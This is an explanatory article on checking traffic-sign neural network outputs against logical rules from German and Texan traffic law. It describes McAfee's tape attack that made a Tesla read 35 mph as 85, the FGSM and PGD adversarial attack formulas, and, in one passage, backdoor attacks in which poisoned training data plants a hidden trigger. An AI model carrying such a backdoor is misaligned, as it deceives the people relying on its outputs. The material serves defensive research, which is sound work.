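# Checking neural perception against logical rules: speed limits, traffic signs and other domain constraints

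## What a consistency check does and which errors it is for

A consistency check compares a neural network's output with explicit knowledge of the domain and flags cases where the two cannot both be right. Road traffic suits this approach because many of the rules a correct output must satisfy are already written down. Laws fix which speed limits an authority may post on which roads, and design standards fix the shape and colour of each sign. A perception network takes a camera image and produces a statement such as "speed limit 80, confidence 0.97". Such a statement can be wrong even when the confidence is high, and a check gives the rest of the system a second indication that it may be wrong.

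*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes a case of this kind in advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). Researchers stuck about two inches of black electrical tape onto a 35 mph sign, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. They tested the sign on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, whose cameras used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The camera's top reading became 85 mph, which appeared on the driver's display. Tesla's Speed Assist feature could pass the reading to the cruise control. When the driver double-tapped the cruise lever, the car began accelerating towards 85, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed.

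McAfee was open about the demonstration's limits. The trick seemed to work only with the first version of that cruise control, a 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera did not misread the sign in what the team called very limited testing, and McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time". Fortune (2020) reported that nobody was hurt. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too. That may be so, but a person who read 85 on an ordinary road would probably look again. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) made the same point, that one would hope the car knew 85 mph limits are not routine. A consistency check is an attempt to make the machine question such a reading too.

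### How a network arrives at a confident label

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a typical sign reader, which they built to run on a small computer in a car. A first network, the detector, draws a box around anything that resembles a sign. The program cuts out the box with a margin, resizes the cut-out to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a second network, the classifier. The classifier computes one raw score for each of 41 classes, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

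$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score of class $c$. The class with the largest $p_c$ becomes the label, and engineers call that largest value the confidence.

With three classes and raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first class gets a confidence of about 98%. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 give the same confidence, because only the differences between scores matter. The confidence measures how far one class is ahead of the others the network knows, not how well the image fits any of them. The formula also doesn't guarantee that answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) deliberately altered images of handwritten digits. One of their networks got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

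This can happen without any tampering. Mishra and colleagues filmed a large decorative roadside board that their classifier labelled "direction" with 89% confidence. The system had an "unknown" label and gave it to another unfamiliar board with 91% confidence, but the decorative board had the same blue background, white lettering and proportions as real direction signs. Averaging over time, the usual remedy for unstable readings, would have made matters worse here. The system locks a label once it accounts for at least three of the last five readings with a mean confidence above 60%, so repeated readings at 89% would lock in the wrong label for the frames that follow.

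### Four sources of error

The simplest source of error is ordinary misreading. The sign is familiar and the image is decent, but the network picks the wrong class, often a similar one such as another speed limit. Published scores understate how often this happens. Mishra and colleagues found that YOLO-TS, a recent sign-reading network, was 89.70% accurate on curated still images but 72.90% accurate on the raw night-time video those images came from.

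Some of that drop should be counted as corruption, since the curators had removed frames with severe glare or motion blur. Corruption is damage to the image or the sign that nobody intended as an attack, such as fog, sensor noise or peeling paint. The paper's own system located and correctly labelled 75.33% of signs in dense city traffic, 68.64% in rain and 62.10% on unlit rural roads. The videos differ in their signs as well as their weather, so the gaps only roughly measure the effects of rain and darkness. In one rainy frame, water drops on the lens spread a car's brake light into a glowing red disc, and the detector marked it as a sign. On the dark roads, the paper attributes most of the loss to signs that the detector never found, which a check on labels cannot catch because they have no labels.

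An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything the model was trained to handle. Accuracy on the video of such cases fell to 37.05%. Mishra and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Some are known types of sign in unfamiliar shapes, materials or lettering, and more varied training data could fix the errors on these. Others are types of sign outside the 41 classes. For these, the only correct answer is "unknown", and more training on the same classes will not change that.

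The remaining source is deliberate. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually limit the attacker to a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most that any single pixel may change; Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, use the common value of 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the network's error, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

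$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of this family, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.

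McAfee's tape far exceeded that 3% limit, turning pale pixels black, but only over a small area. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) treats such alterations as adversarial patches, in which the attacker may change the pixels inside a bounded region in any way but must leave the rest alone. In that paper, the region is a square of up to 2.4% of the pixels. McAfee's researchers first computed stickers that fooled their own classifier, found that the same stickers fooled the Tesla's camera, and then removed them until one strip remained.

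Many experiments on such attacks and on rule-based defences use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a dataset of photographs of German signs in 43 classes. The version in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* has 26,640 training images and 12,630 test images. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, cites GTSRB experiments in which networks trained under logical constraints resisted attacks much better than networks trained without them and did about as well on normal images. But each GTSRB image shows a single sign with little around it, so the dataset suits rules about shape and colour much better than rules about where a sign may stand.

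The boundaries between these sources are unclear, as Mobileye's reply suggests. A scuff or a strip of dirt in the right place might turn a 3 into an 8 just as the tape did, and the car would receive the same report of 85. The cause of the error hardly matters for a consistency check, because whether the check fires depends on what was reported.

### From report to rule and back

Systems that join a neural network to explicit rules are called neurosymbolic. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, define the field as the integration of neural systems with symbolic ones, such as logical systems, and date the term to the early 2000s. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a neurosymbolic task in terms of the input, a set of concepts such as "red" or "octagon", the labels the system must predict, and prior knowledge in the form of a logical formula. The formula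 refers only to concepts and labels, not pixels, so the network has to supply the concepts before any rule can apply. Rules are attractive for driving because they do not need examples. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, note that data on critical scenes are scarce, partly because they are expensive to collect and partly for ethical reasons, and argue that conformity with existing knowledge matters most where training data are scarce.

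Suppose the car in McAfee's test had carried a consistency check. The network's top class is "speed limit 85", which the program turns into a fact that a rule can use, namely that the sign ahead reads 85. The program also adds context, meaning information that does not come from the image under test, such as a map entry that lists the road as an ordinary town street. The check then applies its rules, including one that caps the speed limit for each class of road. A rule about shape and colour would not help here, since 35 and 85 signs look alike in both. The reading, the map entry and the speed cap rule cannot all be true, and this contradiction is called a violation.

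When a reading violates a rule, the car could withhold it from the cruise control, keep the last limit it accepted, use the classifier's most probable class that the rules allow, or leave the decision to the driver. To improve the network afterwards, engineers can add the image to the training data with its correct label, or build the rules into training so that outputs that break them count as errors. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues do the latter with rules such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Their training penalizes the network whenever its confidence in a class exceeds its confidence in the attributes that the class requires.

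Training a network with logical rules differs from checking it against them. Wei and colleagues observe that logic in a training objective is one more quantity to optimise, much like the standard terms that keep a network from overfitting, whereas the systems they focus on use domain knowledge to identify particular errors and then act on them. One method they describe, abductive learning, starts from the inconsistencies between the network and the rules and infers what would remove them, which can be an update to the network or an addition to the rules.

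### What passes and what trips the check

A consistency check detects only outputs that contradict its rules, so a wrong output that fits them passes. In McAfee's laboratory tests, before the team turned to the Tesla, stickers caused a classifier to read a 35 mph sign as 45. A cap strict enough to reject 85 on a town street may well allow 45, and the car would then drive ten miles an hour over the limit without triggering an alarm. The decorative board is even harder to catch. It was blue and rectangular with white text, so mistaking it for a direction sign would have satisfied a rule requiring such signs to be blue and rectangular.

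*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments on four reasoning tasks. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that a hidden trigger in the input later causes a wrong answer. The rules could reject the attacker's chosen answer if it violated them, but not if it satisfied them. The neural part learned the trigger in either case, so any protection came from the logic downstream.

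Agreement over time has the same weakness. Mishra and colleagues measure how often their system keeps the same label for a sign from one frame to the next, and they warn that a system which always gives the same wrong label would score 100%.

The check can also report a violation when the network is right. The map may be out of date, the authority may have posted an unusual limit, or the part of the system that reports colour may have failed. A violation shows that at least one of the reading, the context and the rule is wrong, but not which. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on systems that monitor themselves, stress that a model that flags errors is itself prone to error. They also cite a theoretical result that even accurate error detection can lower a classifier's overall performance if the system cannot reassign the flagged cases to classes with enough precision.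 For example, if the limit is 35 mph, a car that correctly rejects a reading of 85 but settles on 65 is still 30 mph over the limit.

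## Writing the rules

Before a program can check a reading of 85 mph against the law, someone has to write the law as a statement the program can evaluate. The statement must also hold for nearly every correct reading the car makes, or the check will flag correct readings as errors. Meeting this second requirement takes most of the work, because traffic law is full of exceptions and much of it governs how fast people may drive rather than what a sign may show.

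### Four kinds of rule

A permitted-values rule lists the values that exist. Write reads(*s*, *v*) for the network's report that sign *s* shows the limit *v*, and *L* for the set of limits that the law allows anywhere in the country:

$$\text{reads}(s,v) \rightarrow v \in L$$

The arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side must be true. A reading violates the rule only when the left side is true and the right side is false. Engineers in Texas normally set speed limits at numbers ending in 5 or 0, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Speed zone studies*. A Texas version of *L* could therefore run from 15 to 85 in steps of five, and a reading of 38 would violate the rule.

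An attribute rule ties a class of sign to properties that a camera can see:

$$\text{stop}(s) \rightarrow \text{red}(s) \wedge \text{octagon}(s)$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The facts on the right come from attribute detectors, which are models that each detect one property, such as shape or colour.

A context rule makes the permitted set depend on where the sign stands. If sign *s* stands on road *r*, and each class of road has its own set of legal limits, then

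$$\text{reads}(s,v) \wedge \text{on}(s,r) \rightarrow v \in L_{\text{class}(r)}$$

The last kind of rule restricts change over time. Germany's road code, in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), allows authorities to direct traffic only through signs and road equipment such as barriers and signals. The limit that applies to a car should therefore change only when the car passes a sign or moves onto a different class of road:

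$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{limitChanges} \rightarrow \text{newSign} \vee \text{newRoadClass})$$

Here ∨ means "or", and **G**, an operator from temporal logic, means "at every moment". A limit that jumps from 50 to 80 on an empty stretch of street would violate this rule. As an exception, the code lets authorities announce restrictions by radio, television or newspaper when public safety requires it and signs are not feasible.

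### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The stop-sign rule above makes being red and octagonal a necessary condition for being a stop sign. The rule can expose a false report of a stop sign, such as one on a round sign, but it cannot confirm a report, because other things may also be red and octagonal.

Nor does it help with the more dangerous mistake, in which a network takes a stop sign for a speed limit. The network has then not reported a stop sign, so the left side of the rule is false and nothing can violate it. To catch the mistake, an engineer needs a necessary condition for the class that the network did report, such as "a German speed-limit sign is round". A sufficient condition for the true class would also work:

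$$\text{octagon}(s) \rightarrow \text{stop}(s)$$

Unlike the others, this version gives the right label as well as rejecting the wrong one. But it depends on there being no other octagonal signs. That is true of GTSRB, where the stop sign is the only octagon among the 43 classes, but it is less safe on a real street, where a shop can hang up an octagonal advertisement. Likewise, the rule "a blue rectangle with white lettering is a direction sign" would have confirmed the misreading of Mishra and colleagues' decorative board. So it usually makes sense to reserve hard rules, which reject every violation, for necessary conditions, and to give sufficient conditions a weight so that other evidence can override them. Permitted-values and context rules both state necessary conditions.

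### 85 mph on a toll road and on a city street

In McAfee's test, a strip of tape changed a reading of 35 mph to 85 mph. A permitted-values rule for the United States would have accepted that reading because one American road, a toll road in Central Texas, has that limit. *About SH 130 Segments 5 and 6*, published by the road's operator, SH 130 Concession Company, gives the limit as 85 mph, the highest in the country. According to TxDOT's *Setting speed limits*, the general maximum in Texas is 70 mph, but the Texas Transportation Commission may set a limit of 75 mph, or 80 or 85 mph on a highway designed for that speed, if a study finds it safe and reasonable.

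A single road can therefore change the rule for a whole country. The Texas Tribune (2012) reported the decision to allow 85 mph shortly before the road opened. Any list of American speed limits that stopped at 80 mph was out of date once it did.

A context rule can use the condition that Texas attaches to such limits. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 545.353*, the commission may go up to 85 mph only on a part of the state highway system designed for at least the speed it sets. In logic:

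$$\text{reads}(s,85) \wedge \text{on}(s,r) \rightarrow \text{stateHighway}(r) \wedge \text{designSpeed}(r) \ge 85$$

Suppose McAfee's taped sign stood on a Texas city street. The network reads it as 85, so the left side of the rule is true. The map lists the road as a local street, so the right side is false and the reading violates the rule. On the toll road, both sides would be true and the same reading would pass. If the network had correctly read the sign as 35, the left side would be false and the rule would not apply.

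The check needs the highest limit an authority may post, which can be much higher than the default. Counsel Stack's *Texas § 545.352* gives default limits of 30 mph on an urban street and 15 mph in an alley. A default applies where no other limit is posted, and authorities put up signs largely to depart from it. A rule that no sign on an urban street may exceed 30 would reject the misread 85, but also 35, the value actually printed on the sign.

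The Texas condition on high limits is correspondingly loose. It would not reject a reading of 65, or the 45 that McAfee's stickers produced in the laboratory. A tighter cap would have to come from the city, because TxDOT has jurisdiction only over the state highway system and directs questions about city streets to local governments. The Texas Transportation Commission also keeps changing limits on particular stretches of highway, as in its *Minute Order* covering several counties, so a table of posted limits needs regular updates.

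Context must also identify exactly which road the car is on. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that when the toll road got its 85 mph limit, the limit on a parallel highway fell from 65 to 55 mph. A map error that places the car on the wrong road would therefore change which readings pass.

### When a permitted-values rule can never fire

On GTSRB the permitted-values rule is even weaker than in the Texas example. The dataset has eight classes for speed limits: 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h. All eight are legal limits in Germany, as one would expect from photographs of real German signs. A classifier trained on the dataset must choose one of its classes for every image, however strange the image is. If *C* is the set of speed limits it can report and *L* the set of legal ones, then

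$$C \subseteq L \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every reported limit is in } L$$

The rule can never be violated, however an attacker or heavy rain alters the image. Even a classifier that labelled every photograph "speed limit 120" would satisfy it. If this were the only rule, zero violations on GTSRB would therefore not be evidence of accuracy.

Neither the permitted-values rule nor a rule about shape and colour can detect any of the 56 ways to mistake one of these eight signs for another, because all eight have permitted values and are round with a white face, a red border and black digits. Attribute rules are useful on GTSRB for confusions between groups, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit.

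A permitted-values rule is useful when the network can produce values outside the legal set. A reader that recognises digits one at a time might misread 30 as 39. A model that describes the sign in free text might report almost any value, and a classifier trained on signs from several countries might report a limit that is not used in the country where it is operating. If a classifier can output only legal limits, checking whether it has confused one with another requires more information, such as context, earlier readings or the output of a separate digit reader. GTSRB does not label its images with a road class, so researchers who want to use it to test a context rule based on road class have to assign one to each image.

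### A German speed limit in logic

Context rules need numbers, and the default limits seem the obvious source. The table lists these limits for cars from the German code, Austria's code as published by the legal database JUSLINE, and the Texas provisions above.

| Road | Germany | Austria | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street in town | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 30 mph |
| Ordinary road outside town | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 70 mph on state highways |
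| Motorway | no general limit | 130 km/h | 70 mph, up to 85 by order |

The German urban limit looks like the easiest provision to formalise. Section 3(3) of the code sets the maximum within built-up areas at 50 km/h for all motor vehicles, even in the most favourable conditions. A first attempt at a rule might be

$$\text{inTown}(r) \wedge \text{on}(s,r) \wedge \text{reads}(s,v) \rightarrow v \le 50$$

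This is wrong for the same reason as the 30 mph cap in Texas. Section 45(8) lets authorities raise the limit on particular urban roads by putting up the ordinary round speed-limit sign, and section 39(2) gives signs priority over the general rules. A more faithful translation would be

$$\text{inTown}(r) \wedge \neg\exists s\;\text{governs}(s,r) \rightarrow \text{limit}(r) = 50$$

or, in words, if a road is in town and no speed-limit sign governs it, its limit is 50. This is a good rule for deciding how fast to drive. It is useless for testing a sign reading, because it applies only where there is no sign to read.

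The same distinction applies in fog. Under section 3(1), nobody may drive faster than 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 metres. If a car reads "100" from a sign on a country road in such fog, the reading is correct, but the car must still drive at 50 or less. A consistency check that included the fog rule would reject this correct reading, so the rule belongs in the part of the car that chooses a speed.

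The provisions that do bear on readings tell authorities what they may post. Outside towns, section 45(8) lets them raise the 100 km/h default to 120, with the consent of the state's highest authority. In towns it lets them raise the limit but sets no maximum. The highest speed limit among the GTSRB classes is 120, so these provisions rule out none of the eight values on an ordinary German road. A cap of 70 in towns would still be a sensible rule, but the figure would have to come from administrative guidance or a survey of the signs in place. Texas law gives an engineer a firmer starting point because it ties the highest limits to a physical property of the road.

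### Repairing a rule that has exceptions

A hard rule can reject more correct readings than wrong ones. Suppose a rule caps urban speed limits at 70, but in some city 1% of correct urban readings are above 70. Out of 10,000 correct readings, the rule would reject 100. If the network also produced 100 wrong readings, 30 of them above 70, the rule would catch only those 30. These numbers are invented, but the problem is common because most signs are ordinary and most readings are correct.

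If the car has no way to tell which roads have the higher limit, the rule needs a weight. A violation then counts against the reading, and strong evidence from elsewhere, such as clear digits in many frames, can outweigh it. If the city publishes a list of the roads with raised limits, a further condition is better:

$$\text{inTown}(r) \wedge \neg\text{raised}(r) \wedge \text{on}(s,r) \wedge \text{reads}(s,v) \rightarrow v \le 70$$

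The rule can be hard again on every other road. However, the list is one more fact that has to be correct, and the false alarms would return if it were out of date.

A rule that no motorway sign shows less than 60 km/h seems reasonable but can fail at roadworks, because the German code lets authorities restrict traffic there and sets no minimum for the speed limit. Roadworks can often be recognised by their temporary lane markings, which are yellow and override the white ones under section 39(5). A detector for yellow lines could therefore trigger an exception to the rule. Signs mounted on vehicles are harder to handle. Under section 39(6), they remain valid while the vehicle moves and take precedence over fixed signs, so a rule that takes every sign's position from a map will misjudge them.

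The assumptions behind the permitted-values rule may not hold on private land. A factory can put up a 12 km/h sign in its own yard, and neither the German defaults nor the Texan habit of using multiples of five is a reason to doubt it. The simple remedy is to apply the rule only on public roads, which again requires map data.

Speed limit rules must specify the country and unit, because a sign reading 50 means 50 km/h in Munich and 50 mph, about 80 km/h, in Texas. A rule that stores only the number can accept a correct reading and still pass the wrong speed to the cruise control. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* gives a similar example: turning right on red is legal in most American states but illegal in some countries, so a car that crosses a border has to switch its whole set of rules.

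A rule can become obsolete when the law changes. Suppose an engineer wrote a rule in 2023 based on section 45(9) of the German code, which then made it easier for authorities to post 30 km/h on main urban roads near kindergartens, day-care centres, schools, care homes and hospitals. The rule required a 30 sign on such a road to be near one of these places. A later version of the code, from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, adds pedestrian crossings, playgrounds, busy school routes and facilities for people with disabilities. It also makes it easier to fill gaps of up to 500 metres between two existing 30 km/h stretches. The old rule would now count correct readings of 30 signs beside playgrounds as violations. If the car then fell back on the default of 50 km/h, it would pass the playground at 20 km/h over the limit.

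Even the 2023 text did not justify making that rule hard. The list only frees authorities from having to show an unusual local danger, and they could always post 30 elsewhere on a main road if they showed one. After the amendment, the right course is to replace the rule with a new, weighted one written from the current text.

Deleting a rule is also right when it cannot fire, like the permitted-values rule on GTSRB, or when wrong readings violate it no more often than correct ones do. Such a rule carries no information about errors, so keeping it with a small weight does not help.

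Formal methods can also handle exceptions, mostly for driving behaviour. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that keeps a base rule, such as "do not cross a solid line", and adds layers that state when the rule can be broken, for example to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. A monitor can then distinguish justified breaches from unjustified ones. A rulebook instead ranks rules by priority, so that a car may cross a line to avoid a collision. Layers suit sign readings well, since a raised limit or a building site is this kind of exception. Rankings suit them less, because they resolve conflicts between duties, and a sign has one true value whichever rule has priority.

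### Where the rules come from

A statute has authority and a date, and anyone can look up the section behind a rule. Its conditions are often spread over several sections. For the urban limit, section 3 gives the number, but sections 39 and 45 considerably limit when it applies. Summaries are easier to read but risky to copy. *German Highway code*, an official English-language page from German Missions in the United Kingdom, says the limit on country roads is usually 80 km/h. The statute sets it at 100 for cars, and at 80 only for certain other vehicles and cars with trailers. A cap of 80 taken from that page would reject correct readings of 100.

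Attribute rules come mainly from the sign catalogue. The German code illustrates its signs in four annexes and allows variants from the transport ministry's official catalogue. A rule based only on pictures of standard signs can be wrong, because Section 39(4) allows illuminated signs to show white areas as black and black symbols as white. A rule that every speed-limit sign has a white face would reject many correct readings on a motorway with electronic signs, so it needs "or the sign is illuminated" as an alternative.

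Legal experts can help define terms that the law leaves vague. German law requires a "sufficient" distance to the car in front, which a program cannot test without a definition. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications*, Maierhofer and colleagues defined a sufficient distance using advice from legal experts, court interpretations and the German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading. McLachlan and colleagues translated legal text into structured English and then into Boolean logic, and allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match how the police enforce them. That tolerance makes sense for checking a car's speed but not for checking how a system has read a sign, because no sign shows a limit of 52.5.

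Rules can also come from data. For traffic signs, the survey describes inductive logic programming, which extracts rules about shape and colour automatically. For driving, Yu and colleagues used hundreds of recorded lane changes to estimate how much sideways movement counts as interfering with another car. Learning rules from data is useful where the law is vague or doesn't cover a case, and it could supply the missing urban cap from a collection of correctly labelled signs. But a learned rule reflects any gaps in its data. A program could infer from GTSRB that no limit exceeds 120, because the dataset has no higher class, and the rule would reject a 130 sign in Austria. A person who checked the rule against Austria's motorway default would notice the problem.

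The survey, published in October 2025, shows that traffic law is still unevenly formalised. Researchers have written temporal-logic versions of highway rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, right-of-way rules at urban intersections, and safe-distance rules. Rizaldi and colleagues formalised several rules in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and verified some of them by machine. In 2021 the US Federal Highway Administration began work on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles. Most projects cover only some of the rules, and the survey describes it as "daunting" to encode even one country's full traffic code and keep it current.

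Engineers working on perception have less to build on. The perception methods in the survey use rules about shape and colour, or about which labels can go together, such as a type of road user and its action. The traffic-law formalisations it describes cover how a car should move. They do not suit a sign check well, because they start from provisions addressed to drivers, such as section 3 of the German code, while the check needs provisions addressed to the authorities that put up signs, such as section 45. An engineer who wants to test readings against speed-limit law may well have to formalise much of it from scratch.

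Language models can do part of that work by reading an entire legal code and proposing formulas. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that such output should be treated only as a candidate specification, never as an authoritative one. They cite TARGET, a system in which a model translates traffic regulations into a small formal language. Ordinary software then checks the translation against that language and builds driving tests from it. When a check fails, engineers can return the draft to the model for repair. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications* gives reasons for such caution: language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or give inconsistent answers. It describes a safer alternative in which legal experts write rules in restricted English and a program converts them into temporal logic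 in a fixed way.

Zheng and colleagues list several checks for a drafted specification, and the mistaken urban rule shows why one or two of them are not enough. Suppose a model reads section 3(3) and drafts "in town, no sign shows more than 50". The formula is well formed, so it passes a syntax check. It compares km/h with km/h, so it passes a type check, which would have caught a confusion of miles and kilometres. Some readings satisfy it, so it is not self-contradictory. It also passes a superficial traceability check, because the figure of 50 does come from the section the model cites. Only the last check on the list, conformance with observed behaviour, would expose the mistake, because the rule rejects every 60 and 70 when engineers run it on correctly labelled signs from German towns.

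That test works only if the collection contains such signs. The paper also recommends versioning each specification and recording its origin, its assumptions and how far it has been validated. For the urban rule, the record would name sections 3, 39 and 45, the date of the text and the towns where the test signs stood. When section 45 is next amended, an engineer can then find and retest every rule that depends on it.

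## Turning network outputs into facts that rules can test

A rule that every stop sign is octagonal can test a classifier's label only if an attribute detector identifies the sign's shape. The detector provides grounding, the link between a symbol such as "octagon" and the images it applies to. The rule compares the label with the detector's output, not with the sign itself, so the detector's errors matter as much as the classifier's.

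*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) describes a check of this kind for GTSRB. Separate networks predict a sign's class, shape and colour, and the program combines their outputs into a state such as (stop sign, octagon, red). The rules allow 43 of the 1,720 possible states, one for each class. In one test image, the class network labelled a partly hidden sign "keep right" with 96% confidence, while the other two networks correctly predicted a yellow square. Keep-right signs are blue circles, so the check rejected the label.

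### Separate networks, shared networks and classical vision

Kirchheim and colleagues trained a separate network for each attribute because they suspected that detectors with shared layers would make the same mistakes on the same images. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) later found in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* that sharing layers sharply weakened this kind of check. Separate networks take more memory and computation, although they can run in parallel.

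Using one network with several outputs takes less computation. In the system by Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues, a single network turns the image into 512 numbers. Small networks called heads use those numbers to predict the class, shape, colours, icon and category. Each attribute head has only two layers of weights, so an extra attribute adds little computation, which matters on a small computer in a car. But all the heads use the same 512 numbers, so an attack that distorts those numbers affects the input to every head.

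Classical computer vision can report some attributes without any training. In *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023) used OpenCV, a standard vision library, to select the pixels within a given colour range, trace the outline of the selected area and fit a polygon to it, so that eight corners indicate an octagon. An engineer can inspect each step when the answer is wrong, and stickers designed to mislead a neural network are not particularly likely to change the number of corners. But people set the colour ranges by hand, and orange street lighting can push red paint outside its range. A branch across the edge of a sign can also add corners.

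A newer option is to ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. *SignReasoner* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for a sign's colours, shapes and patterns. In one sample answer, the model describes a sign as blue, with "the standard shape of a traffic direction sign". A rule can test the colour but not the shape, because the shape description only repeats the sign's class. If a model infers the shape from the class, the shape it reports will agree with its label even when the label is wrong.

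### Attribute labels that come from the class

A shape network needs training images with shape labels. For traffic signs, a short table can supply them, so that every image labelled "stop" also gets the labels "octagon" and "red". Kirchheim and Ortmeier labelled all 39,209 of their training and validation images from the expected colour and shape of each of the 43 classes, without anyone having to look at the images again.

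Labels made this way describe the sign as it was manufactured. A stop sign that has faded to pink or been painted green is still labelled "red", and one whose corners are hidden by snow is still labelled "octagon". A network trained on many such images learns to report the colour and shape a sign ought to have. The rule should be tested against the sign's actual appearance, since otherwise it only compares the standard design with what the network has learned about that design.

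The same problem occurs in bird classification. A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts attributes and then chooses a class from those attributes alone. Its main benchmark is a bird dataset called CUB. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that the original annotators labelled each photograph separately and recorded how certain they were, from "not observable" to "definitely". Later users of the dataset reduced the 312 attributes to 112 and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species carried identical labels. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that these labels can be wrong when a photograph is cropped or a bird's appearance changes with age or sex.

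GTSRB has only one octagonal class, so the images labelled "octagon" are exactly the images labelled "stop". A shape network could learn to recognise octagons by the word STOP and ignore the outline, and no training image would contradict this. This would be a reasoning shortcut, in which a model satisfies the rules but its attributes do not have their intended meanings. Using a separate network for shape does not prevent it. Engineers could test for it with a blank red octagon and a round board with the word STOP, and add such images to the training set if the network misclassifies them.

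Labelling each image individually avoids most of these problems but takes work. Mishra and Lone (2025), in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, present a dataset of 14,044 labelled signs from India, with a "tampered" class for boards that are broken, rusted, vandalised or covered with pamphlets. The annotators verified every label three times. The system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports for each sign whether something blocks the view and whether the content is readable. A rule can use such a report as a condition:

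$$\text{stop}(s) \wedge \neg\text{blocked}(s) \rightarrow \text{octagon}(s)$$

The symbol ¬ means "not". This version no longer rejects a real stop sign behind a branch. However, an attacker can switch the rule off by making a sign look blocked, so the car should treat any sign that looks blocked as unchecked rather than as passed.

### Top answers, probabilities and calibration

The simplest way to turn a detector's output into a fact is to keep only its most probable answer. Kirchheim and colleagues do this, which makes the rules easy to run but discards the detector's uncertainty. A shape network that gives 51% to "circle" and 49% to "octagon" produces the same fact as one that gives 99% to "circle". Either output would make a hard rule reject a stop sign, even though 51% is very weak evidence for a circle.

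Keeping the probabilities lets a program measure how well a set of outputs fits a rule. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2024), in *Trustworthy Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a "no passing" sign, which should be round and red. Suppose the network gives 0.8 to the class, 0.7 to "circle" and 0.9 to "red". One option is to multiply the three numbers, and the other is to take the smallest:

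$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.50 \qquad\qquad \min(0.8,\,0.7,\,0.9) = 0.7$$

The product is the probability that all three answers are right if their errors are independent, and the minimum is that probability if their errors overlap as much as possible. Choosing a formula therefore means assuming how the errors are related. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, which combines the attribute probabilities with a model of how attributes and classes depend on each other.

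This arithmetic works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. A common fix for a badly calibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a number *T* before the softmax. Suppose a shape network gives "circle" a raw score of 4 and "octagon" a raw score of 0, with no other options. The probability of an octagon is 1.8% with *T* = 1 and 11.9% with *T* = 2, a large difference for a program that weighs a possible violation against other evidence.

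Temperature scaling makes no difference to a hard rule applied to top answers, because the top answer stays the same. Kirchheim and colleagues note this, and when they added temperature scaling to the part of their system that uses confidence, their traffic-sign results did not change significantly. Calibration therefore matters mainly for weighted rules. Calibration also depends on the images that engineers use to choose the temperature, *T*. A value chosen on clear daytime photographs may be wrong at night, and an attacker can aim for high confidence as well as a wrong answer.

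### A stop-sign rule learned from two images

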